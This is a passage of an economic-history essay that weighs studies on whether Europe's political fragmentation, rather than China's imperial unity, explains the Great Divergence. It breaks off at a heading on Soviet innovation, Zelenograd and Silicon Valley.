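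Even if the effect is real, it isn't good evidence that war made Europe richer, because city population is a poor measure of prosperity when people move to cities out of fear. A peasant who leaves a burned village for a crowded town adds one person to the urban population but may be poorer than before. Dincecco and Onorato suggest that crowding people together later helped them trade and exchange ideas, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

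### Did independent cities do better?

Europe's self-governing cities seem like a success for divided power, because their merchants did not have to wait for a prince's permission and no prince could easily seize their property. Stasavage (2014), in *Was Weber Right?*, studied 173 western European cities that had reached 10,000 inhabitants by 1500. He counted a city as autonomous if its inhabitants chose their own government and it controlled some of its taxes, courts or defence. By this definition, 81 were autonomous at some time.

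On average, autonomy made no difference. Autonomous cities and cities under princes both grew by about 27 percent a century. But the average hides a change over time:

| Years of autonomy | Average growth per century |
|---|---|
| None | 27 percent |
| Under 100 | 28 percent |
| 100–200 | 42 percent |
| 200–300 | 15 percent |
| 300–400 | 18 percent |
| 400–500 | 7 percent |

Stasavage then allowed for a city's size, its location and the century. In one version of his model, an autonomous city's advantage, in percentage points of growth per century, is

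37.3 − 0.295 × years of autonomy + 0.0004 × (years of autonomy)².

A newly autonomous city therefore grows about 37 points faster than a similar city under a prince. This advantage disappears after about 160 years, and then the autonomous city falls behind. When each city is compared with its own past instead, the advantage disappears after about 108 years. The exact timing is uncertain because the simple averages in the table are highest in the second century of autonomy.

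Stasavage thinks the cities' own rulers caused the decline. Merchants held most seats on the governing councils, and craft guilds later gained some. These groups protected their members' property but also kept out competitors. This did little harm at first, when the members were often the most enterprising people in the city, but it did more once the best opportunities were in new trades that outsiders wanted to enter.

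A prince could sometimes open up such a city, because more producers meant more tax for him. In 1346, the Visconti family took away the right of towns in Lombardy to impose such restrictions. Lombardy's textile industry then seems to have innovated more than that of Tuscany, where guilds still had political power. Independent power inside a region can therefore slow growth if the people who hold it use it to exclude others. This is consistent with Mann's account, in which stronger states built on earlier local freedom.

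Stasavage did not measure the guilds' restrictions, so his explanation remains a reasonable guess. Also, 73 of the 81 cities became autonomous between 1100 and 1299, so the data on cities with long autonomy come mostly from later centuries. He allowed for changes that affected a whole region, such as the opening of Atlantic trade. But if something else in those centuries hurt self-governing cities in particular, its effects would be hard to distinguish from those of long autonomy.

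### How much division was best?

Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2019), in *Political Geography and Pre-Industrial Development*, asked a similar question about states of every size. They traced who ruled 1,940 European cities each year and compared this with the cities' populations between 1100 and 1850. Cities did best under middle-sized states, though the advantage was modest and appeared mainly after 1500. City states had done well in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, but their advantage then faded, as Stasavage also found.

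Their explanation is that medieval kings mostly took wealth and gave little back. A city near the edge of a kingdom was better off because the king's officials had trouble reaching it. Later governments provided more useful services, such as courts and protection for trade, so cities gained from being close to the capital. Borders also became harder to cross, which made it more valuable to belong to a state with a large domestic market.

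Cervellati and colleagues also counted the states within 50 kilometres of each city. Cities with more states nearby grew faster in the thirteenth century but more slowly in the early modern period. Similarly, nearby large cities in other states seem to have helped a city grow in the Middle Ages, but by the eighteenth century only those in its own state did.

This is a problem for the view that more division is always better, because northwestern Europe was pulling ahead of China just when being divided into many small states had become a disadvantage. But it does not contradict Scheidel, since a Europe of middle-sized states still had no empire ruling the whole continent.

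The results give little evidence about how cities would have done under a very large empire. When Cervellati and colleagues ranked states by size, they left out land under the Ottoman, Russian, Mongol and Seljuk empires, because much of the territory of these empires lay outside the maps they used. The remaining large states were mostly kingdoms with powerful neighbours. France under Louis XIV, for example, was large by European standards but faced much more competition than Ming China did.

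### Did parliaments cause growth, or did growth cause parliaments?

Abramson and Boix doubt that political institutions caused the growth of Europe's cities. Using data on more than 300 states and semi-independent territories, they measured a parliament's strength by the share of years in each century that it met, counting town councils as parliaments in city states. Territories with more active parliaments had more townspeople. But when Abramson and Boix compared each territory with its own past and removed trends common to all of them, they found that towns did not grow faster after parliaments began to meet more often.

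They argue that fertile land gave some places a head start. By 1200 these places had more towns, and the towns had more craftsmen, who improved their methods through practice and taught them to apprentices. For every thousand extra townspeople an area had in 1200, it had about four thousand extra in 1800. Areas with more textile and iron-working centres before 1500 also had larger urban populations in 1500, even after allowing for how urban they had been in 1200. The towns' merchants and craftsmen were also rich and numerous enough to make rulers accept parliaments. On this view, parliaments and growth went together because both came from early towns.

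War plays only a small part in this account. Abramson and Boix found that it had no clear effect on the number of townspeople, although the effect was positive when they measured growth in percentage terms. Parliaments met slightly more often when there was more fighting nearby, probably because rulers needed money. But territories that lost their independence usually lost their parliaments too. An independent territory's parliament met in about 25 more years per century than under foreign rule. Division between states therefore seems to have protected the division of power within them, whether or not either made cities grow.

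Cox had already objected to this measure of parliaments when Boix used it in earlier work. Rulers called parliaments when they needed money for war, so a parliament that met every year was not necessarily more powerful than one that met every five years. Cox instead asked whether a parliament met at all during a century and whether it controlled taxes, and he did find an effect on growth. He also cited an argument that early prosperity can't be enough to produce parliaments, because Europe was probably poorer than Byzantium, the Abbasid caliphate and China around the year 1000, but only Europe went on to develop parliaments.

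Cox is right that counting meetings is a crude measure of power, so the disappearance of the effect doesn't prove that parliaments were useless. But Abramson and Boix have shown that the higher urbanization of places with parliaments isn't enough to show that parliaments helped. Schönholzer and Weese also found that states with more active parliaments had higher quality scores, but this result calls for the same caution. They had suitable data for only 26 states, and the early towns that made some states prosperous could also be why they had parliaments.

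A head start in 1200 also doesn't rule out a role for division. Craftsmen may have kept improving their methods for six centuries because no ruler could stop them everywhere. Abramson and Boix can't test this, because none of the territories they study belonged to an empire that covered most of Europe.

### From differences within Europe to the difference with China

Most of these studies compare European cities with each other. This avoids many problems, because Paris and Antwerp had much more in common than Paris and Beijing. But these comparisons can't show what Europe as a whole gained from having no emperor.

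If the absence of an empire raised every European city's growth from 10 percent to 25 percent a century, comparing Paris with Antwerp would not show the effect, because both cities benefited. Much of the supposed advantage of political division was shared across Europe in this way. For example, people anywhere in Europe, even under strict rulers, could read a book that had escaped the censors by being printed in Leiden.

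Comparisons within Europe can also make division look better than it was. If two states have equal populations and 5,000 merchants move from the badly run one to the well-run one, the first loses 5,000 people and the second gains them. A researcher comparing the two would then see a gap of 10,000, even though Europe's total population had not changed.

The usual statistical controls don't solve this. Most of the studies subtract whatever affected all their cities in a given century, so that a plague or a run of good harvests doesn't distort the results. But nearly all the cities also shared the absence of an empire, so the same step removes most of the effect of that absence.

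Only Cox compared Europe directly with China and other regions. His comparison includes more than a thousand cities but only five regions. Of these, only Western Europe after 1200 had both high political division and many parliaments. Western Europe also differed in religion and coastline and had fewer nomads on its borders, and five regions are too few to separate the effects of all these differences.

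Within China, Cox found that the link between cities' growth rates was weakest after the Ming came to power and restricted trade. It was strongest after commerce revived in the sixteenth century, but even then it was less than half as strong as in Western Europe. This supports the idea that an emperor's policies could hold back trade across a whole region. The revival also shows that conditions could improve a good deal without the empire breaking up.

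Schönholzer and Weese suggest that China had too little competition between states and India too much, while Europe was close to the best amount. They did not estimate the effects of competition in China or India, so this is only a hypothesis. A better test would compare Chinese cities in centuries when the country was united and when it was divided. This would be difficult, because periods of division often began with invasions or civil wars that would have ruined cities anyway.

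As Koyama admits, we therefore still don't know how much division mattered. Schönholzer and Weese's figures allow a rough estimate of how much cities grew because better states replaced worse ones, which is one part of the argument. Their 2,182 cities came under a different state 2,917 times, or about 1.3 times each. If each change made a city 8.7 percent larger, better government would have made the average city about 12 percent larger. But according to Abramson and Boix, Europe's urban population grew from 8.4 million in 1300 to 23 million in 1800, an increase of more than 170 percent. Better government would explain only a small part of that growth.

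The true effect of competition could be much larger, because a king might have governed his cities better to avoid losing them. If most of Europe's kings did so at about the same time, these studies would have removed the improvement along with the general trend.

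## What did division cost, and which cases count against the theory?

A ruler with no serious rivals could tax his subjects less and spare them most wars. China's emperors often did both, so Europe may have grown despite its divisions. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) explains why China's emperors so often had no serious rivals, and why the country's peaceful periods ended in some of the deadliest disasters of the premodern world.

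### One dangerous frontier

Nearly all of China's serious invaders came from the north. Sea, jungle and mountains protected its other borders. Horsemen from the steppe could raid Chinese farmland and retreat across grassland where infantry could not follow. Even Guangzhou, in the far south, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is. Western Europe faced weaker enemies, including Vikings, Arabs and Magyars, from several directions.

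Ko and his colleagues model a continent as a line with people spread evenly along it. Enemies can attack one end or both. Each ruler chooses a capital and an army, and a ruler who leaves too many people unprotected faces a revolution. The army gets weaker the farther it operates from the capital. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter to march for 18 days, but three to march for 31.

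A severe threat from one side favours a single state, while milder threats from both sides favour two. Suppose a continent pays 100 in taxes, and holding off a severe threat at one end costs 60. An emperor can afford that. If two kings divide the continent, each collects 50, and the one facing the threat can't afford to hold it off. Now suppose weaker enemies threaten both ends. Each king can guard his own end for 20, but an emperor supplying both from one capital might have to spend 110, which is more than he collects.

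If nobody attacks, the emperor needs no army, while the two kings still arm against each other. Their military spending is wasted until raiders arrive. The kings' armies then protect at least as many people as an emperor's would. The emperor protects only as many people as he must, and may keep the rest from rebelling with low taxes. An empire should therefore have lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but heavier losses when its defences fail.

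Ko and colleagues tested whether nomadic attacks from the steppe encouraged Chinese unity, using records for each decade from 220 BCE to 1839. Nomads attacked about 2.5 times a decade on average. Each additional attack was associated with a 1.2 percentage point fall in the probability that China was united in the same decade, and a rise of about 2 points in the next decade. Because unity tended to last, the long-run increase was 6.3 points per attack, or 8.3 points when estimated with a second method.

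The link is weaker after controlling for the climate, a time trend and the periods when nomads ruled northern China. The coefficients then imply a long-run effect of only about 3.7 points. The periods of nomadic rule matter because the Mongols and Manchus united China by conquering it, which is different from Chinese regions uniting against them.

Most of the other evidence fits the theory. Beijing or Chang'an (modern Xi'an), both near the northern frontier, was the capital for more than 80 percent of the years of unified rule. In 1750, taxes per head were about 6 percent of a bare subsistence income in China, compared with 27 percent in Europe. China's population also rose and fell more sharply than Europe's. It dropped by about 30 million, or roughly a third, during the Mongol conquest, and by up to a quarter when the Mongols' dynasty collapsed. Before 1750, five wars in China killed more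 than five million people each, compared with two in Europe, though all such death tolls are very rough.

Ko and his colleagues suspect that these collapses also destroyed knowledge. Before cheap printing and technical manuals, a technique could disappear when the craftsmen who knew it died. Their argument supports division even if divided societies were no more inventive, because Europe might have gained its advantage simply by losing less of its existing knowledge.

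But disasters can't explain the Yangzi Delta's long decline in income per head, which began around 1700, when the Qing had brought peace and the population was growing. Division did nothing to stop the Black Death. The number of European states rose from 61 in 900 to 114 in 1300, although outside threats had faded by then. Ko and his colleagues accept that their model can't explain this rise, and point to the Church and the independent cities that had grown up while Europe was weak.

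### Markets without a common ruler

Tolls in series were one way political division hindered trade. In *States*, a paper on markets and public goods, the economic historian Epstein considers such division the main barrier to trade before industrialization. Suppose two neighbouring towns would both be safer if each sold grain to the other when the other's harvest failed. Each still prefers to keep its own grain, whatever the other does, so both ban exports and a local crop failure becomes a famine. A single ruler of both towns could order them to trade.

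Epstein cites a study by the economists Carol Shiue and Wolfgang Keller, who found that eighteenth-century China had a more intensive grain trade than Europe over distances above 250 kilometres. China's waterways explain some of this. Epstein also thinks that war hurt Europe's economy mainly by interrupting trade rather than by destroying buildings and equipment.

Epstein distinguishes Smithian growth, in which people become richer by specializing and trading, from Schumpeterian growth, in which they become richer by using new techniques. He thinks that political stability helps Smithian growth but can hold back Schumpeterian growth, because established groups protect their privileges. Division helps craftsmen carry techniques from place to place and combine them.

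On this view, an empire could have been the better system for several centuries and then become the worse one once further growth depended on new techniques. That would help explain why China was ahead for so long. But Epstein doesn't think divided societies adapt easily. Europe's overlapping privileges were also a lasting obstacle, and major economic changes tended to follow political crises, such as those in the late Middle Ages and the seventeenth century.

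He also leaves open which system recovers better from a disaster. Small states can choose remedies that suit local conditions, but a large one can send troops and supplies from provinces that escaped harm. The small states do better in Ko's population figures, mainly because China's worst disasters left no undamaged centre to send help.

### War as a useful accident

Jean-Laurent Rosenthal, an economic historian of France, and R. Bin Wong, a historian of China, go further in *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011). In the History News Network's *Why Did China Fall Behind Europe?*, Wong sums up their view: "Europe succeeded despite rather than because of political competition". He says Europe was poor for much of its history because it was at war, while China's peace allowed large markets and a detailed division of labour.

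They think war had one unintended benefit. *Beyond divergence* (2011), a commentary on the book, explains that soldiers made the countryside dangerous, so manufacturers moved into walled cities. Labour was more expensive there, which gave manufacturers a reason to invest in labour-saving equipment. Chinese manufacturers could stay in the villages and employ cheap peasant workers.

Suppose the labour for a batch of cloth costs 12 in a city and 8 in a village. In peacetime, a manufacturer chooses the village. If he expects soldiers to destroy goods worth 5 per batch there, the village costs him 13, so he moves to the city. There he buys a machine that costs 2.5 per batch and cuts labour costs by a quarter, because it saves him 3. In the village it would have saved only 2, less than it cost.

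Ma (2012), reviewing Rosenthal and Wong's *Before and Beyond Divergence*, finds the idea stimulating but the evidence thin. Rosenthal and Wong give no systematic figures for how often each region was at war or what the wars cost, and little evidence that the Chinese countryside was safer than Europe's. This is a serious gap, given the invasions and rebellions in China that Ko and his colleagues describe.

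Rosenthal and Wong say that peace inside England let cotton manufacturers settle in Lancashire, where wages were low and coal was plentiful. Ma points out that they also use peace to explain why China did not mechanize. He suggests that wages in England as a whole were already high, perhaps because of Atlantic trade. If competition between states had created that trade, rivalry would have helped Europe after all.

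Rosenthal and Wong's explanation still depends on division, because without rival states there would have been less fighting and so less pressure on manufacturers to move into cities. But if Europe's advantage came from expensive urban labour, another region would gain nothing from division unless war happened to raise its labour costs too.

### How inventive was China?

Song China is the best example of invention under one emperor. In a lecture, Mokyr (2019) calls the China of the Tang and Song dynasties "technologically sophisticated, literate, commercialised". Its people printed with movable type, used paper money and made the first gunpowder weapons. They did so under a powerful government. *Social Organizations and Political Institutions* (Mokyr and Tabellini, 2023) cites Scheidel's estimates that the early Song state ruled about 20 million households, had an army of perhaps more than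 a million, and collected nearly a tenth of the country's output in taxes.

Defenders of the theory reply that the Song had dangerous rivals, which is a good explanation for the weapons and the high taxes but not for the spread of quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. In 1012, after a drought, the emperor had officials distribute this rice to farmers in the Yangzi and Huai regions. A single ruler spread a useful technique faster than neighbouring kings might have copied it from each other.

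Koyama, borrowing Goldstone's phrase, describes Song China as capable of a "growth efflorescence", an economic expansion, based on trade and cities, that did not turn into modern growth. But the Mongols completed their conquest of the Song in 1279, so nobody can know how long the expansion would have lasted. The Song record is strong evidence that people under a single ruler can innovate, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have kept innovating for several more centuries.

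During the Warring States period, seven main kingdoms competed, cities grew, and craftsmen made cast iron in large quantities. Confucians, Legalists and many other schools argued with each other, and according to Mokyr and Tabellini, thinkers moved between courts looking for better employment. Much of this resembles early modern Europe. But the same rivalry led kings to concentrate power, until Qin conquered the rest and destroyed the conditions that had encouraged new ideas.

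Many Chinese scholars have seen the result as progress. *Why China Succeeds* (Xia, 2026), which is openly sympathetic to China's political tradition, credits unification with a common script, standard weights and measures, and uniform axle widths for carts. It traces the drive towards unity to floods on the Yellow River, since a broken dyke upstream endangered everyone below it. Later, examinations opened government posts to men who were not born aristocrats.

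These were real benefits, and seven kings would have struggled to agree on a common script and measures. The argument about water is weaker. Xia praises the Dujiangyan irrigation system, which still serves tens of millions of people in Sichuan, but Qin's governor built it in 256 BCE, before unification. Dutch farmers also maintained shared dykes for centuries through local water boards. Managing a river requires cooperation along its course, but not across a whole continent.

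Weapons offer a closer comparison with Europe. According to Koyama, Tonio Andrade stresses how often China was divided and at war before 1683, and doubts that competition between states explains the military gap between East and West up to that date. Chinese forces could still beat Europeans in 1662, when the Ming loyalist Zheng Chenggong forced the Dutch to surrender their main fort on Taiwan.

Andrade nevertheless accepts that competition between states drives military innovation. He objects to the picture of China as an empire that was always united and at peace. Later events support him on both points. The Qing destroyed the Zunghars, the last great nomadic power on the steppe, in the 1750s, and Ko and his colleagues report that real military spending then fell steadily until the 1850s. Britain easily defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. If Andrade is right, China fell behind in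 weapons because of a century or two of unusual security, not because of any permanent feature of its government.

### Division without an industrial revolution

India was divided for much of its history and did not industrialize first, which shows that division alone is not enough. But India is a less clear test than it looks, because the Mughal Empire ruled most of the subcontinent by 1700. When the empire broke up, the states that succeeded it had only a few decades before the British East India Company began conquering them. India was therefore least divided just when northwestern Europe was pulling ahead.

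Southeast Asia fits the theory less well. Burma, Siam and the Vietnamese states fought each other for centuries, and no empire united the region. But the region had far fewer people than Europe, and its scholars wrote in several unrelated languages, so Mokyr could say that a new idea had only a small audience there. Portugal and Spain also began seizing some of its most valuable ports in the sixteenth century, and the Dutch East India Company took more in the seventeenth.

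Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but adding a new condition for every region that doesn't fit is risky. The claim that division works only with a large audience, strong states and no foreign conquest describes Europe quite closely, so few other regions could prove it wrong. Historians have also done less work on India and the Middle East, which Koyama observes is partly why Scheidel treats both more briefly than Europe and China.

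City-states offer better evidence because they succeeded for a time. Archaeologists have found signs that classical Greece grew for several centuries. Koyama cites estimates that Britain's income per head did not exceed that of fifteenth-century Italy until after 1800. Greece and Italy each had many small states, whose people shared a language or at least a written culture.

City-states were vulnerable because they were small. A wall or a fleet costs much the same whether ten thousand people pay for it or a million, so defence cost more per person in a small city, and a rich one was a tempting target. Macedon defeated the main Greek cities in 338 BCE. In the 1550s, Siena spent so much on new fortifications that it could not pay for an army to relieve them, and it surrendered in 1555. Koyama thinks Europe after Rome was unusual because it produced, perhaps for the first time, a lasting system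 of medium-sized states.

### Coal and colonial land

Pomeranz, the best-known member of the California School, offers the strongest economic alternative in *The Great Divergence* (2000). Before industrialization, people needed land for almost everything, including food, wool, cotton, timber and firewood, so a growing population cleared forests and exhausted the soil. Pomeranz argues that the Yangzi Delta and Britain both faced this limit, and that Britain escaped through luck. Coal replaced firewood, and the Americas supplied cotton, sugar, grain and timber that would otherwise have required British land.

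Aoki (2022) models this in *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence*. At first, everyone has to farm and makes simple goods at home in their spare time, so manufacturing never improves. If the supply of land suddenly increases, fewer people are needed to grow the same food. The others become full-time manufacturers, who get better with practice and make tools that raise farm output further.

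In a simplified version, food output is

land^(1/3) × labour^(2/3).

If land doubles and the population needs the same amount of food, the labour required falls to about 71 percent of its previous level, so the other 29 percent of farm workers can leave farming. In the full model, population growth may absorb this gain, and the economy escapes the Malthusian trap only if the increase in land is large enough. A plague also leaves more land per person, but Aoki finds that its effect is smaller than the combined effect of coal and American imports.

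The model shows that Pomeranz's explanation is coherent. But it assumes that extra land becomes available and that manufacturing improves automatically once people work at it full time, which are the two things that most need explaining. Yet Europe before 1700 already had many full-time craftsmen, as did Song China.

The dates are also a problem for the explanation based on coal and colonies. Broadberry and Zhai trace northwestern Europe's upward path to the fourteenth century, before Europeans had reached America. Coal and colonies could still have sped up growth, but they can't have started it.

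Mann and Scheidel argue that rivalry between states helps explain why Europeans took colonies, so that part of Pomeranz's account depends on fragmentation. His other cause, coal, doesn't depend on it. Pomeranz points out that China's main coalfields lay in the northwest, far from the Delta's workshops, and that their miners had to prevent explosions, while English miners had to pump out water. The first steam engines did that pumping. Political division didn't cause the flooding in English mines, so coal is an additional cause. It can't replace the whole theory, however, because someone still had to work out how to build the engine.

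### Clans and corporations

Greif, Mokyr and Tabellini offer a more recent explanation in *The Great Divergence and the Great Reversal*, a summary of their book *Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025). It concerns how people cooperated when the state was too far away to help. Around the year 1000, people in both China and Europe needed schools, insurance and ways to settle disputes. The Chinese increasingly relied on clans, whose members shared a male ancestor. Europeans relied on associations of unrelated people with a common purpose, such as guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing towns, which the three writers call corporations.

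A person was born into a clan and could hardly leave it. Clans preferred to settle quarrels through elders and reputation, and they ranked members by generation and age. In seven villages in northern China around 1900, almost half of the local leaders owned less land than the village average, and some of the richest households held no formal authority. Members of corporations had fewer family obligations to each other, so they needed written rules. Corporations developed elections, majority voting and the principle that "what touches all should be approved by all", which jurists later applied to parliaments.

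A European town controlled its own walls, courts and taxes, so a king had to bargain with it. Clans did not govern territory this way, and emperors used them to collect taxes and keep order. Greif and colleagues also think corporations encouraged invention. Scholars could choose between universities, and a business owner could profit by replacing hired workers with a machine. It was harder to replace workers who were relatives, as the Asian Review of Books' *Two Paths to Prosperity* points out.

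Mokyr and Tabellini combine this explanation with fragmentation. They say China's early unity and Europe's long division came first, and that clans and corporations then amplified the difference. The order of events supports them. China had been an empire for most of a thousand years before clans spread among ordinary people, and western Europe had gone without one for about five centuries before universities and self-governing towns appeared. Weak kings gave these institutions room to grow, and the institutions then made it harder for kings to become strong.

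A version that starts with the family would be a more serious rival. Between the sixth and eleventh centuries, the Western Church discouraged marriage between cousins and insisted that brides consent, which weakened large kin groups. In a review of Scheidel, the economic historian Jan Luiten van Zanden suggests that family life in northwestern Europe already had too little hierarchy to support an empire. Frankish kings, for example, divided their lands among their sons, which helped break up Charlemagne's empire. If van Zanden is right, family structure caused both political division and economic growth, and division may deserve less credit for that growth.

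Nobody has separated these possibilities convincingly. Family customs can't fully explain the empires, since Rome ruled much of western Europe for centuries. But the Church's marriage rules could have encouraged corporations even under a strong emperor, so some of what Greif and his colleagues describe may not have required political division.

### What else did division need?

The cases differ in at least four ways besides the number of states:

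| Case | Did rivalry last? | Could most states survive? | Did ideas cross borders easily? | Were there strong independent bodies within states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Greece | Until 338 BCE | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warring States China | Until 221 BCE | No | Yes | Few |
| Song China | Until 1279 | No | Mostly within one large state | Few |
| Northern Italy | Until about 1500 | No | Yes | Yes |
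| Southeast Asia | Yes | Some | Less easily | Uncertain |
| Northwestern Europe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only one row has "yes" throughout, and that region industrialized first. One success is too few to show statistically that all four conditions were necessary, but some of them have better support than others.

Of the theory's conditions, the survival of the competing states has the clearest support, because Greece and northern Italy met nearly all the others but their states lost their independence. To survive, states had to be large enough to defend themselves but similar enough in strength that none could conquer the rest. The Warring States also had rivalry and a lively exchange of ideas, but few nobles, towns or priests could refuse the king of Qin the men and taxes he needed. This suggests that independent bodies within each state mattered too.

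People in different states also needed to communicate, but they may not have needed a common religion. Epstein reports that in the thirteenth century, Genoa's merchants probably did more business with Muslims in the Levant than with Christians in France, Spain and Italy. This counts against Mann's view that Christian morality made long-distance trade possible. Scholars probably needed more in common than merchants did, because they had to read each other's books, but Latin or a good supply of translations could meet that need.

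All four conditions together may still not be enough for industrialization. The Dutch Republic had strong towns, a free press and powerful rivals, and it survived as an independent state for two centuries. Yet people in Holland were hardly richer around 1800 than in the 1590s. The Dutch burned peat and had very little coal of their own, so Pomeranz may be right about the last step, industrialization, even if divided power helps explain the earlier ones.

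## Have modern one-party states paid a penalty in innovation?

Modern one-party states are a tougher test of the theory than the old empires. The Ming court could ban sea voyages, but it left most workshops to decide what to make. Soviet planners set output targets for every large factory in the country. If concentrated power holds back new ideas, the penalty should have been heavier in the Soviet Union than in Ming China. The penalty is hard to measure, because most one-party states started poor, and a poor country can grow fast without inventing anything.

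Economists distinguish catch-up growth, which comes from adopting what other countries already have, from frontier growth, which comes from inventing something new. Suppose the leading country's output per worker stays at 100, and a poorer country closes 2 percent of the gap each year. At 20, the poorer country adds 1.6 in a year and grows by 8 percent. At 80, it adds only 0.4 and grows by 0.5 percent, although it is copying as well as before. So a boom in a poor one-party state is not evidence of innovation, and a slowdown in a richer one is not necessarily evidence that one-party rule has held innovation back. New products are better evidence, as are comparisons between countries that had similar chances to grow.

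### Exploring and scaling up

In *How Progress Ends* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey builds a theory of history on this distinction. He argues that decentralization suits exploring new technologies, while bureaucracy suits scaling them up. When nobody knows which design will work, a country needs many people who are free to try different ones. Once a design is proven, much of the remaining work is building factories, training workers and setting standards, which a ministry or a large corporation can organize. Countries therefore need to change their institutions as they approach the technological frontier, and the people who run the old ones usually resist.

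In an interview with Science|Business, Frey cites Prussia as an example of successful scaling, because its integrated industries came to rival Britain's despite Britain's earlier lead in technology. His article *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) adds cases from after the Second World War. France and Italy grew quickly with state planning and state-owned firms. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. All three countries struggled when innovation shifted to computers and software. In the United States, antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T had opened markets to new firms.

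France, Italy and Japan were democracies, so Frey's theory is more about how a country organizes its economy than about whether one party rules it. A fused regime is the extreme case, because a would-be inventor who fails to persuade the authorities has nobody else to ask.

Jewell's *Book Review* in the Arts Fuse, an online magazine, offers counterexamples. One is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, whose regulated monopoly let it pay for long-term research. Jewell adds that national telephone monopolies in Europe and Asia pioneered digital switching and early mobile phones. Bell Labs made one of the century's most important discoveries, the transistor, in 1947. But AT&T licensed the transistor to dozens of other companies from 1952, and two newer entrants to the field, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, developed the integrated circuit. This suggests that a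 monopoly can make a discovery, but that many firms are needed to find its uses.

Waber, in *A Decent Book that Could Have Been Great*, objects that Frey credits cartels for Germany's rapid growth in the nineteenth century but blames them for slow growth in America. Frey could reply that cartels suit a country that is catching up better than one that is exploring. But a historian who knows how things turned out can label each period to suit the theory. A fair test would classify the periods before looking at the growth rates.

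### Did Soviet technology stop improving?

For a while, the Soviet Union was very good at catching up. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, estimates that in the 1950s output per worker rose by 6 percent a year and total factor productivity by 2.8 percent, up from 0.6 percent in the 1930s. Popov finds the pattern very similar to Japan's growth from the 1950s to the 1970s, and to Korea's and Taiwan's somewhat later. But Soviet productivity growth then fell every decade and was negative by the 1980s.

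Soviet growth slowed while the country was still far behind the United States. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet income per head in 1973 was a little over a third of the American level, while Japan's was more than two-thirds. The Soviet Union still had plenty of foreign technology left to adopt, so reaching the technological frontier can't explain the slowdown.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. They attributed the decline in growth to falling returns on new machines and buildings, because Soviet industry had unusual difficulty replacing workers with capital. They did not find that technical progress had slowed.

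Their disagreement with Popov is partly about a formula. A common assumption is that capital can replace labour fairly easily:

output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3).

If replacing labour is harder, a better formula might be

output = 1 ÷ (1/3 ÷ capital + 2/3 ÷ labour).

With labour fixed at 1, the two formulas give these results:

| Capital | Output if capital replaces labour easily | Output if it does so with difficulty |
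|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

Suppose a country increases its capital from 1 to 8 and its output rises from 1 to 1.41. An economist using the simpler formula would expect output of 2 and conclude that productivity had fallen by 29 percent. With the more complex formula, the same economist would conclude that productivity hadn't changed and that the country had too many machines per worker.

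If Easterly and Fischer are right, the usual claim that Soviet technical progress dried up is wrong, or at least unproven. They also note that Japan and Korea relied just as heavily on adding capital. But Japanese and Korean firms kept finding ways to replace scarce workers with new machines, which is itself a kind of innovation. The Soviet Union's difficulty in replacing labour may therefore reflect an innovation penalty. National growth figures can't settle this, since they also reflect bad farming, waste and poor quality.

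### Who made the new products?

The Hungarian economist János Kornai looked at products instead. In *Innovation and Dynamism*, he asked which economic system had produced the revolutionary innovations of the modern age, such as the computer, the mobile phone and the internet. He credited capitalism with every revolutionary new product for civilian use, and said the socialist system could at most develop new military ones.

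"Every" is a little too strong, because the Soviet Union was making synthetic rubber on a large scale in the early 1930s and opened the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid in 1954. Even with a few such cases added, the imbalance is enormous and can't easily be due to chance. If the socialist countries had had one-tenth of the world's capacity for innovation, the probability of their producing none of fifty independent breakthroughs would be about 0.5 percent (0.9 to the fiftieth power).

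But the breakthroughs were not independent, because many of them grew out of the same few American inventions. *Contributions of the Electronic Semiconductor Technology*, a paper in the CIA's archives, reports that all but one of the 19 pivotal innovations in semiconductors came from the United States. France, Britain and Japan contributed hardly any of these, although they had private firms and elections. If Kornai's fifty products came from ten clusters of related inventions, the socialist countries would have had a 35 percent probability of missing all ten by chance. Kornai's evidence is therefore weaker than the length of his list suggests, although it covers many fields besides electronics.

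Eastern Europe did not lack inventors. In 1974 the Hungarian engineer Marcell Jánosi built a small floppy disk in a hard plastic case, years before such disks became common in the West. His employer, a state enterprise, never mass-produced it and let the patent lapse. In a market economy, he could have taken the design to another manufacturer.

### Why managers avoided new products

A Soviet factory director had good reasons to avoid anything new. Suppose he earned a bonus of 100 roubles for each month his factory met its target. Switching to a better radio would stop production for six months and lose him 600 roubles. Afterwards the factory could beat its old target, which would earn him an extra 50 roubles a month. He would need a year of this to break even. But planners based new targets on past output, so they would soon raise his. If they did so after six months, he would have recovered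 only 300 roubles and would have to work harder for his normal bonus. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

He also had little to gain from pleasing customers. Goods were so scarce that people bought the old radio anyway, and nobody could start a rival company to sell a better one.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found the same problems in the computer industry. Factories sacrificed quality to meet their quotas, and managers had too little incentive to take risks. Because of secrecy, teams duplicated each other's work without knowing it. Design institutes were separate from factories, so engineers sometimes had to redesign products that the factories couldn't make. Customer support was poor, so designers had little idea of what users needed.

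Most of these are faults of central planning, and a one-party state could avoid some of them by allowing private firms. But the CIA also reported that Soviet officials restricted access to computers because they feared people would use them against the regime. This comes more directly from fused power, because the government that feared dissent also ran the computer industry, an arrangement most countries don't have.

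### Zelenograd and Silicon Valley

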